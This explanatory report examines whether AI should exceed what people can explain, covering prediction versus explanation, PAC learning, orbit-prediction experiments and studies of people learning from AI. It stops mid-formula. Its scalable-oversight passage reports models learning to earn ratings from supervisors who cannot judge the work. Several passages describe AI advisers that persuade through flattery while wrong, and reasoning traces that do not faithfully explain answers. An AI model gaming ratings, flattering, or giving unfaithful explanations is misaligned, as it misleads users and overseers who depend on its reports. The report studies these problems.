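# Should AI surpass what humans can explain? Superhuman performance and the limits of human checking

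## What the question asks

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn skills from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. At some tasks these programs have reached superhuman performance, which means that they do a stated task better than the best people, by a stated measure. Often nobody, including the engineers who built the program, can say why a particular output is right. People can see the answer and sometimes confirm it, but they lack an explanation that a person could understand and use on the next case.

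One argument for building AI that surpasses what humans can explain is that a program limited to what people can already explain would add little besides speed. But people who cannot follow a result may be unable to tell when it is wrong, which is a reason to worry about such systems. Both arguments depend on how these systems learn and on what exactly people cannot do when they "cannot explain" something.

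### How a model learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes them as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called "weights", and training changes them. The network produces an output from an example, the output gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After billions or trillions of examples, the network is good at whatever the score measured. Nobody writes the skill down, and the network relies on patterns that the adjustments happened to produce, so its makers can find it as puzzling as anyone else does.

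The source of the score therefore matters a great deal. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the first score is how well the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Later stages use rewards. In one method, people rate the model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In another, which suits mathematics and programming, software compares the output with the correct answer, called the ground truth, or runs tests on it. Unlike a human rating, which records approval, a good automatic check records whether the answer was right.

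Many recent language models write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers train models to do this because models solve harder problems when they can work in steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace wrongly answered "sugar cube" and added a fluent line-by-line justification. A model with a trace considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly answering coffee bean. But just before answering, it wrote that the pencil and the candle fit well because height and drowning are "not key to how they are made or used", which does not support the claim. A reasoning trace helps to produce an answer, but it may not explain that answer.

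### Four abilities

Four abilities are easy to confuse here:

- **Predicting** is giving the right output for a new case, with or without a reason.
- **Explaining** is giving an account of why something is so that a person can grasp and apply to new cases.
- **Persuading** is getting somebody to accept a claim, true or false.
- **Checking** is finding out whether a result is correct, which may or may not involve understanding it.

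A good human expert can usually both reach the right answer and explain it, so people rarely separate the two abilities in ordinary speech. An experienced doctor's hunch is a familiar exception. *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, a focus-group study, describes the feeling as "There's something wrong with this patient but I don't know exactly what."

Such hunches can be very good predictions. In a study of 444 patients with signs of infection, *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) asked emergency doctors in Basel to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each patient was to have a bacterial infection. The doctors did this after a brief first contact, before they had any laboratory results or scans. When a randomly chosen patient with a bacterial infection was compared with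 one without, the infected patient had the higher rating about 87% of the time, after adjustment for age and sex. The figure for the best blood marker was 76%.

Laboratory tests settled who had been right in 201 of the cases. For the others, three specialists reviewed the patients' charts without seeing the first doctor's rating, and a fourth decided the cases on which they disagreed. The first doctor had made a prediction at the bedside with no way yet to check it, and the specialists could later check it without needing the doctor's reasons.

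The same doctors, however, recognised only 57% of the patients who would die within 30 days. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, followed 1,487 patients of general practitioners in Spain. Patients who gave their doctor a "sense of alarm" had about five times the odds of a serious diagnosis within two months, but only 12% of the alarms were followed by one. Hunches about children have a poorer record. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* covered 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections and found that, after adjusting for other factors, gut feeling did not predict which children would return. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that junior doctors' hunches were an especially weak guide to serious bacterial infection. Since all these hunches lack an explanation,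 their track record is what separates the good ones from the bad, and a good record on one task is little evidence of reliability on another.

People can also explain something without being able to predict it. A medical student, for example, might explain clearly and correctly how bacteria cause sepsis, then fail to recognize it in a patient.

Persuading needs none of the other three. A doctor with a reassuring manner can convince a patient of a wrong diagnosis, and written advice can do the same. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated AI-written medical answers of low accuracy as about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such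 as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some participants the model consistently argued for the right answer, and for others it consistently argued for the wrong one.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the model that was always right, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. These were short exchanges on trick questions, many of the participants were students, and people may be warier when more is at stake. But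 the experimenters could provide the feedback that improved participants' judgement only because they had chosen questions with known answers. They could not have done so for questions nobody can answer.

### Two readings of "surpass"

AI that surpasses what humans can explain might do things no person can explain, such as finding a winning plan that nobody understands, or it might explain things better than people do. A system could have either ability without the other. This report is mainly about AI whose results nobody can explain. AI that explains well is relevant as a possible remedy, because it could teach people what it had found.

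Some evidence suggests that AI can put into words what experts cannot. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) starts from Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", which fits the doctor's hunch. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert mathematics tutors and drawn up a three-step guide to answering a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 real tutoring exchanges, with both novice and expert replies, and told it to extract the experts' way of thinking. People who had never tutored mathematics then used either the interview-based guide or the AI-written one. Those with the AI-written guide came closer to the experts' standard, by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

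That is a modest result, and GPT-4o also did the scoring. The AI-written guide made replies clearly more caring, but the two guides did not differ significantly on usefulness. The AI-written guide told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement, whereas the guide from the interviews listed encouragement as one option among many. So the model picked up something that experts do but tend not to stress. But this was a human skill, and the experts were available for comparison, so explaining a skill that no person has would be a harder test.

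An AI's explanation can also fail in a way that is hard for the person reading it to notice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles. They got 37% right on their own and about 50% right after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation of that answer, their confidence rose but their accuracy didn't change, so by the definitions above, the explanation persuaded them without explaining anything to them.

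Results were much better on logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants who saw the AI's answer with its own explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 55.5% for those who saw the same answer with a human expert's explanation. The first group also did better than the AI, which got only 60% right, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Each group had just 20 people. The remedy seems to help on some tasks and do harm on others, and participants can't reliably tell which from their own sense of having understood.

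### What would show that a result is right

Three kinds of result often come up in this debate. A move in a game is right if it improves the player's chances of winning, and playing the game out many times shows whether it does. A forecast gives the probability of a future event. Forecasting contests rank people and machines by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes, because judging a forecaster requires a long record. A mathematical proof is right if every step follows from what came before, and a patient reader or a suitable program can check each step.

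None of these tests requires an explanation, and some are far easier than producing the result. The standard example is a completed sudoku. Bonato's *The P vs NP problem* describes how a person checks one by scanning the rows, columns and three-by-three boxes to make sure each contains every number from 1 to 9 exactly once. That takes 27 short inspections, plus a quick check that the printed clues are unchanged. A child can do it in a few minutes, though the puzzle may have taken an adult all evening. The check doesn't show how the solver got there, because someone who copied the answer from the back page would hand in the same grid as someone who reasoned it out.

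Mathematicians have not proved that finding an answer is harder than checking one in general. This is the P versus NP question. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains that fast methods for finding the answers may exist but not yet have been discovered. In practice, finding is clearly harder than checking for many tasks, but for others checking is harder. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test for its effects on health.

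Wei then argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because a quick and reliable check supplies the score needed for training. This explanation is convincing. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have set for it, but this is weaker support than it looks because, as he partly concedes, researchers rarely adopt benchmarks that are hard to check.

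Much valuable work is hard to check, more like the diet than the sudoku, and this creates the problem of scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, add that the oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. Training can use any score, so people can keep rating work they cannot judge, and the model will keep getting better at earning high ratings. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the mistakes that survive such training to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Researchers have proposed solutions such as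 debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. This leaves the question of what training should reward when people cannot judge the work.

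## Whether machine learning aims at superhuman prediction

One answer is that training should reward accurate prediction, whether or not anybody can explain the results, and that machine learning has aimed at this all along. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers train models to reduce error.
2. They judge the models on cases that the models have not seen before.
3. The model that does best on those cases need not be one that people can explain.
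4. Therefore machine learning aims at prediction beyond what people can explain.

The premises are more or less true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. They are also not about how well people do the task, so a conclusion about *superhuman* prediction requires a further step. A program that reads postcodes slightly less accurately than a postal clerk may still be worth building because it is cheap.

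### Training scores and purposes

Developers reduce a model's error as a practical means to their goals, which differ. Symbolic regression, for example, searches for a short formula that fits some data. It reduces error like any other method, but the result is an equation that a physicist can read and dispute.

Other systems do more than predict. A game-playing program chooses moves, and a theorem-proving program writes proofs, some of which are also good explanations. "Prediction" could cover these if it meant producing the right output for a new input, such as a winning move for a new position, but then almost any competent behaviour would count as prediction and the conclusion would mean very little.

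The conclusion holds up better as a description of what most researchers have done. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) complain that the field has overwhelmingly favoured purely predictive models and treated explanation as an afterthought. Their alternative, which is still only a plan, is to build models from reusable mechanisms, each made up of a set of things and a rule for how they change.

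The standard example of prediction without explanation is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had struggled with that problem for decades. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Machine Learning*, quote Greg Bowman, director of the protein-simulation project Folding@home, who objects that AlphaFold does not explain how proteins fold. It also does not show how their moving parts work. Boge and his co-editors ask whether such tools will change the aim of science from explanation to "mere" prediction. Researchers still argue about this, which suggests that the field has no single settled aim.

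### What success on unseen cases guarantees

Developers test models on unseen cases because a model could score perfectly on its training cases by memorising them. The theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant founded in 1984, gives conditions under which success on past examples carries over to new ones. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains the theory's central result with the example of a bank that wants to predict which customers will default on a loan.

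The bank considers some set of possible rules, or hypotheses, and one of them is correct. It collects past cases and looks for a rule that fits them all. The number of cases it needs is

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

where

- **m** is the number of past cases, each drawn independently at random;
- **|H|** is the number of hypotheses under consideration;
- **ε** (epsilon) is the error rate on new cases that the bank will tolerate;
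- **δ** (delta) is the chance it will accept that a worse rule slips through;
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule has a chance below 1 − ε of getting one random case right, so its chance of getting all m right is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all m right is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring |H|e^(−εm) to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

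Suppose the bank considers 2^100 hypotheses, about a million trillion trillion, and sets both ε and δ at 0.01. Then ln(2^100/0.01) is 69.3 + 4.6 = 73.9, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 7,400 cases. If a rule fits all of them, the bank can be 99% confident that it will be right on at least 99% of new customers. Squaring the number of hypotheses, to 2^200, raises the number of cases needed only to about 14,300.

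This guarantee doesn't depend on explanation, because the formula uses the number of hypotheses but not their content. Aaronson connects it to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, because each hypothesis can be described more briefly when there are fewer of them. But a person may still be unable to understand a rule that fits into 100 bits of computer memory.

The formula also has gaps as an account of prediction. It covers only finite sets of hypotheses, though a later version replaces the number of hypotheses with a measure of how flexible the set is. It gives no method for finding a rule that fits, and if the assumptions behind modern cryptography are correct, in some cases no efficient method exists. Aaronson thinks the most serious gap is the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A bank that learned its rule during a boom has no guarantee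 that the rule will predict well in a recession. Aaronson compares this kind of learning to a student cramming for an exam with last year's problems.

### Why the most accurate model may be hard to explain

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for putting accuracy first in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs. One culture of statisticians assumes that the box contains something fairly simple, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, then estimates the weights and draws conclusions from them. The other culture treats the inside as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts the outputs well.

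Breiman thought that nearly all statisticians belonged to the first culture and that it had misled them. He argued that conclusions drawn from a model that fits nature badly are about the model and may have little to do with nature. He still wanted to learn how nature works, but thought statisticians should do so by finding an accurate model and then extracting information from it. He also pointed out that many quite different models often predict about equally well. This makes any single model's explanation less trustworthy, but it also supports the case for interpretable models, because one of the equally accurate models may be easy to understand.

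Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), distinguished two uses of statistics. Explanatory modelling tests a theory about causes, while predictive modelling produces values for new observations. The best model for one purpose may not be the best for the other, because the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is randomness that no model can remove. Bias is error from using a wrong model, and variance is error from estimating the model's details from limited data. Someone who wants the true explanation tries to keep bias low, while someone who wants good predictions cares only about total error and will accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more.

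When data are scarce, a model that explains an outcome inaccurately can predict it better than an accurate one, even if both are simple enough for anyone to follow. Suppose that raising some factor by one standard deviation raises an outcome by 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Leaving the factor out adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error. Including it requires estimating its effect, which adds about 1/n with n examples. With 50 examples that is 0.02, so the model that ignores this real cause predicts better. Above 100 examples, the model that includes it predicts better.

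Large neural networks are difficult to follow at all. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) examined models of how brain cells respond to sights and movements. Older models were mostly simple sums. A scientist could see without calculating that more light in the part of the visual field that excites a cell would make the cell respond more strongly. Following the philosopher Henk de Regt, Chirimuuta counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

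The simple models worked well in a limited range of artificial experiments. Neural networks predict far more accurately, but it is hard to work out what they compute from their connection weights, and Chirimuuta concludes that in these cases accuracy trades off against understanding. This conclusion concerns particular models of brain cells and is not a general law. Twenty years earlier, the same researchers could pursue both accuracy and understanding with the same models.

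### Whether prediction could be enough

*Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (Hooker and Hooker, 2018) sets out the case for making do with "naked prediction", meaning numbers with no account of what exists or how it works. Many systems are too complicated for anyone to have a good theory of them, but machine learning can make predictions with or without one. People already rely on some predictions that nobody can explain, including medical ones, so theories may be an optional aid.

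One argument for theories over naked prediction is that theories are useful in new places. A physicist who has worked out gravity from our solar system can apply it to any other. But Hooker and Hooker point out that a defender of naked prediction can answer that in the other solar system we again need only the right outputs for the inputs, and a sufficiently good predictor would supply those too.

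They do not accept the argument themselves, mainly because they think understanding what the world is made of has value in itself. They also tentatively suggest that computers' rounding errors may spoil predictions about systems that change their behaviour abruptly. This objection is weak, since rounding errors also affect simulations built on a theory that everyone understands. The phrase "sufficiently good predictor" is a more serious problem, because if all the training data came from our solar system, the PAC guarantee does not extend to any other.

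The physicist David Deutsch made a different argument against the idea in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He imagines that aliens give us an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. We would still have to design a spaceship before we could use the oracle to help build it. The oracle could then predict that our design would explode on take-off, but we would have to work out why and what to change. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, because it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out, and nobody thinks this makes theories unnecessary.

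Deutsch's argument is good, but a fast, cheap oracle would be more useful than it implies. Testing real rockets is expensive when they explode, whereas a computer could submit a million designs to the oracle overnight, keep the best ones, alter them slightly and try again. That might be enough to find a molecule that sticks to a certain protein. It would work much less well where nearly every design fails completely, because the failures would give little indication of how to improve the design. So Deutsch's argument is strongest for inventions very unlike anything that already works.

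Explanations help there because they apply to situations far from the ones that prompted them, a property Deutsch calls "reach" in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Aaronson gives the example of predicting what would happen if the Sun suddenly disappeared, which nobody has data on.

Deutsch also holds that good explanations are hard to vary. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, repeats Deutsch's example of the Greek myth that the goddess Demeter causes the seasons. The story would work just as well with another god, which is a sign that Demeter was not explaining anything. Habaraduwa concludes that methods that learn patterns from data cannot achieve reach, but this goes too far. Symbolic regression also learns from data, and if it arrives at Newton's law of gravity, the law has the same reach as when Newton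 wrote it down.

### Looking for a theory of explanatory learning

PAC learning gives a precise account of when a learner can predict. Aaronson calls finding a similar account of explanation an outstanding open problem. Such an account would cover someone like Einstein making predictions about phenomena "different in kind from anything yet observed".

*Explanatory Learning* (Norelli, Mariani and colleagues, 2022) is one attempt. It sets up a miniature universe in which each object is a row of six positions, each holding a coloured square, a coloured pyramid or nothing. A secret rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", divides the objects into two groups. The learner first sees 1,438 rules written in a language it does not know, each with 1,000 sorted objects, and must work out what the language means. Then, for each of 1,132 new rules, it sees 32 sorted objects but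 not the rule, and must sort 1,176 more.

Their system has two neural networks. One proposes up to 300 rules, and the other interprets each one and checks it against the 32 objects. The system keeps the rule that fits best and uses it to sort the rest. It found the right rule for 880 of the 1,132 new cases, or 78%.

An ordinary network of similar size, trained both to sort the objects and to write down a rule, sorted 90.5% of the objects correctly. But its sorting matched the right rule in only 22.5% of cases, and the rule it wrote down was right 3.5% of the time. A user who looked only at predictive accuracy would have thought that the network understood the universe fairly well.

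This is a promising way to build a learner, but it falls well short of the theory that Aaronson asked for. The researchers guaranteed that a correct rule existed in the language and that the 32 objects were enough to identify it, while scientists have no such guarantees. The new objects also came from the same tiny universe as the old ones, so the experiment did not test reach in Deutsch's sense. And there is no counterpart to the PAC formula for how much evidence an explanation needs.

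### The orbit experiment

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines the gap between prediction and explanation using a famous example from physics. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed very good predictions of their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. The paper tests whether a network that could make predictions like Kepler's had found anything like Newton's law.

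The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. Then they trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

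Next the researchers trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that had already learned this law should need only a few examples. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

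They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different nonsensical formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, relative positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible.

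A similar test on the board game Othello suggests an explanation. Networks trained on game records nearly always predicted legal moves. But when the researchers further trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training had rewarded predicting the next move, and the network had learned enough about the board to do that.

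So near-perfect prediction of one thing is poor evidence that a model has found the underlying law. This matters because, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* points out, researchers already use predictive models for chemical compounds that nobody has made. It also weakens the defense of prediction without explanation, since the orbit model predicted positions almost perfectly but did poorly when the researchers tested it on something else.

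The experiment does not show that such networks cannot find the law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had fed in the positions. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were next to each other. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make it more robust.

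They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, its internal values closely matched the dimensions of the ellipse, as in Kepler's approach. With only two, they matched the gravitational force almost perfectly. The reason is fairly intuitive. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last one bends it. A network given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute the bend, which depends on the force.

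Liu and colleagues already knew the answer, which helped them succeed. They chose two positions because Newton's theory needs two, and they knew to look for force inside the network. They did not get the network to output a law. The Newton-like network also predicted worse than the Kepler-like one, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have meant discarding the Newton-like one.

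The orbit model also reveals little about large language models, which were trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions in five solar systems, with the strength of the force at 10 of 450 moments, but no hint that these numbers were forces. Most of their guesses for the other moments were poor, and they failed to recognise a case of Newton's law. The masses within one solar system stay fixed, so anyone who tried the law could have calculated every missing force there from a single known value.

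Later models do better at a related task. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, gave 14 language models 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In one part, they altered a published equation, for example by adding a term, and hid the new version inside a simulator. The models chose experiments to run and tried to recover the hidden equation. A model earned 50 points out of 100 for reproducing the published equation from memory, and 75 if it also found most of the new terms. OpenAI's GPT-6 averaged 72, compared with 58 for the earlier GPT-5.5, so it often found structure it could not have memorised.

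The models could still fit data well without finding a sound law. In another part of the test, they proposed formulas for real scientific data, and the researchers separately scored how well each formula fitted new data and whether it respected the known science. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. On one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist.

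## How much of a machine's skill people can explain or learn

A physicist can read a formula and reject it if it contains a made-up resonance peak. Most of what a neural network has learned is in its connection weights, which nobody can read that way. How much people can still explain depends on which of at least four obstacles they face.

### Four obstacles to explanation

Some skills are tacit, meaning that people can use them but not describe them. Michael Polanyi's example was that we can recognise a face we know among a million others, but usually can't say how. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that for decades "knowledge engineers" turned human expertise into programs that were easy to understand. But these early AI developers could not get rules for recognising faces, because people did not know what rules they used.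 Learning from examples avoids this problem, because people only have to say whose face is in each photograph.

The same approach works for physical skills. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes programs that learned to fly aircraft and operate cranes from records of people doing so. The programs could be more reliable than the people, because averaging over many records removes occasional slips. So machine learning succeeded partly because it did not need anyone to explain the skill, and it is not surprising that it often fails to produce an explanation.

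An explanation can also be too long for people to understand. Early researchers trained programs to judge chess endgames using decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the board. Although people had carefully chosen which features of the board to include, the trees were so complicated that chess experts struggled to understand them. Yampolskiy points out that anyone could in principle convert a neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

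A third obstacle is that the explanation may need concepts that people lack. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may use concepts unknown to people, or they may just drop information that the network no longer needs. However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in a program trained without human games.

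Finally, an explanation may be plausible but unfaithful, meaning it does not report what actually produced the answer. The clearest human cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When researchers showed an instruction only to the half that can't speak, a patient might obey it and then confidently invent a reason for doing so. The patient was not lying, and a listener who had not seen the instruction would have had no cause to doubt the explanation.

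### Yampolskiy's argument

Shortening an explanation makes it easier to take in but leaves things out. Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions of advanced AI there is no way around this, so no explanation of them can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. His main argument is roughly this:

1. A large network's decision depends on billions of weights.
2. An explanation that leaves some of them out is not completely accurate.
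3. An explanation that includes them all is just a copy of the network, which nobody can understand.
4. No method can shorten every possible description without losing information.
5. Therefore some decisions have no accurate explanation that people can understand.

He gives the example of a network that approves loans using a hundred facts about the applicant. If the bank mentions only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

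Step 4 is a mathematical fact. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty string, so no code can give each of the eight its own shorter version. The same is true for strings of any length. Yampolskiy adds that an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but would then sometimes have to reject the best decision.

Step 4 shows only that *some* descriptions can't be shortened. Random strings are the standard example, but a network that does well on new cases has found some pattern, so it is not random. Describing that pattern might still take a lot of text, but we can't tell from the counting argument whether it does.

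Step 2 sets a standard that almost no explanation meets. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives the example of an employee who explains that they were late because the bus was cancelled. The explanation leaves out nearly everything about the morning, but it is a good one if the employee would otherwise have been on time. A bank could similarly tell an applicant that the network would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. The bank can test this short explanation by changing the income figure and running the network again.

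A better version of the worry comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*. She points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. People often explain a complicated model with a simpler one that usually gives the same answers. The simpler model must therefore misrepresent the complicated one in some cases, and an applicant whose case is among them will get a false reason for the decision.

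Yampolskiy also conflates why a system gave an answer with why the answer is right. He says a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This is a good explanation of why the move is right, and it doesn't involve the program's weights.

The opposite view, which Páez attributes to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, is that complexity never prevents explanation, because an explanation is still an explanation however many laws and facts it contains. They would accept a full list of a network's weights, plus the details of the input, as an explanation of its output. Páez objects that nobody can verify the weights in the network's hidden layers, but anyone with the model's files can look them up. His better objection is that a list of particular numbers lacks the generality of a scientific law. He would rather judge whether people understand a system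 by how successfully they use it.

### Whether "too much to hold in mind" means "impossible to understand"

Yampolskiy's conclusion also requires him to assume that people can't understand something unless one person can hold it all in mind at once. But people often get around the limits of their memory. Most of us can't multiply two six-digit numbers in our heads but can do it on paper. No engineer knows every part of an airliner, but engineers together know enough to find out why one crashed. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people working full-time would need nearly four years to read the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. One person with a search tool can still check whether the text contains a particular sentence.

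New concepts are even more useful, because they shorten the explanation itself. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a beginner looking for a win in two moves has to consider every move, every reply and every move after that. If a "pair" means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty, the beginner can instead follow a one-sentence rule: make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the beginner completes the other. Similarly, Sarkar notes that physicists can describe many flowing liquids with equations that ignore individual molecules.

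Such a concept may not exist for every network. Physicists know the equations for three bodies moving under gravity, but in general they can only calculate the paths numerically. A group that divides up the work can also end up with a result that no member understands. And a patient person with enough paper could carry out every step of a program without understanding it.

Yampolskiy is probably right that some decisions will have no explanation a person could grasp in the time available, but he has not shown that these will include the important ones. His suggestion that ideas requiring an IQ above 250 are out of reach does not show this either, because IQ ranks people against each other and does not measure which ideas they can learn. He also compares people listening to a superintelligence to small children who are told that the stork brings babies, but those children grow up and learn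 biology. The comparison assumes that adults can't make similar progress, which is what he needs to prove.

### Michie's three standards

Experiments can show how much people learn from a particular machine. The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning in 1988, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it learns from data.
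- **Strong:** the program also states what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form, such as a set of rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do measurably better than they could have done by studying the data alone.

*Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) says that later definitions kept only predictive accuracy because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that most modern machine learning meets only the weak standard, including AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

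But people have learned from AlphaGo. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human Go players have improved since those matches by breaking with traditional strategies. So a machine can make people better at something without stating any rules, which means that meeting a higher one of Michie's standards doesn't always require meeting those below it.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) tested in a controlled experiment whether people could learn a strategy from machines and pass it on. Machine players had found a strategy that involved deliberately accepting losses. In some groups, the first generation of human learners could learn from the machines, and later generations learned from earlier ones. The first generation in these groups scored about 405 points more than the first generation in human-only groups. By the fourth generation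 the estimated advantage was 229 points, with a wide margin of error, so the advantage had probably shrunk but not disappeared.

To test the ultra-strong standard, researchers compare two groups of people on new problems:

effect of explanation = average score with the machine's explanation − average score after studying examples alone

Muggleton and colleagues were the first to show a clear benefit. Their participants could not work out a relationship from examples, but they could correctly apply the program's definition of it. People can apparently use some ideas easily that they would struggle to discover themselves.

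### When explanations make people worse

The effect can also be negative. Ai and his co-authors invented the Island Game, which has exactly the same structure as noughts and crosses. Players claim territories on a map, and a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. Most people don't notice the shared structure and have to learn the game from scratch.

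A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned the rules into text and pictures. They recruited people online and analysed the results of 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Half studied examples with the correct moves marked, and the other half also saw the program's explanations. Everyone answered 15 questions before training and 15 after.

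The explanations helped people find wins in two moves (p = 0.028) but made no clear difference to finding wins in one move. People who had seen the explanations were worse at finding wins in three moves after training than before it (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", in which an explanation must be simple enough to learn and take less mental effort to use than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move saved no effort, since anyone can see a line that needs one more territory. The rule for winning in three moves was too complex to learn. Players had to make one pair, then get from there to a position in which the two-move rule works. People who remembered only part of it may have been worse off than people who had never seen it.

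They measure simplicity by the number of possible rules a learner would have to search through:

number of possible rules = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

where

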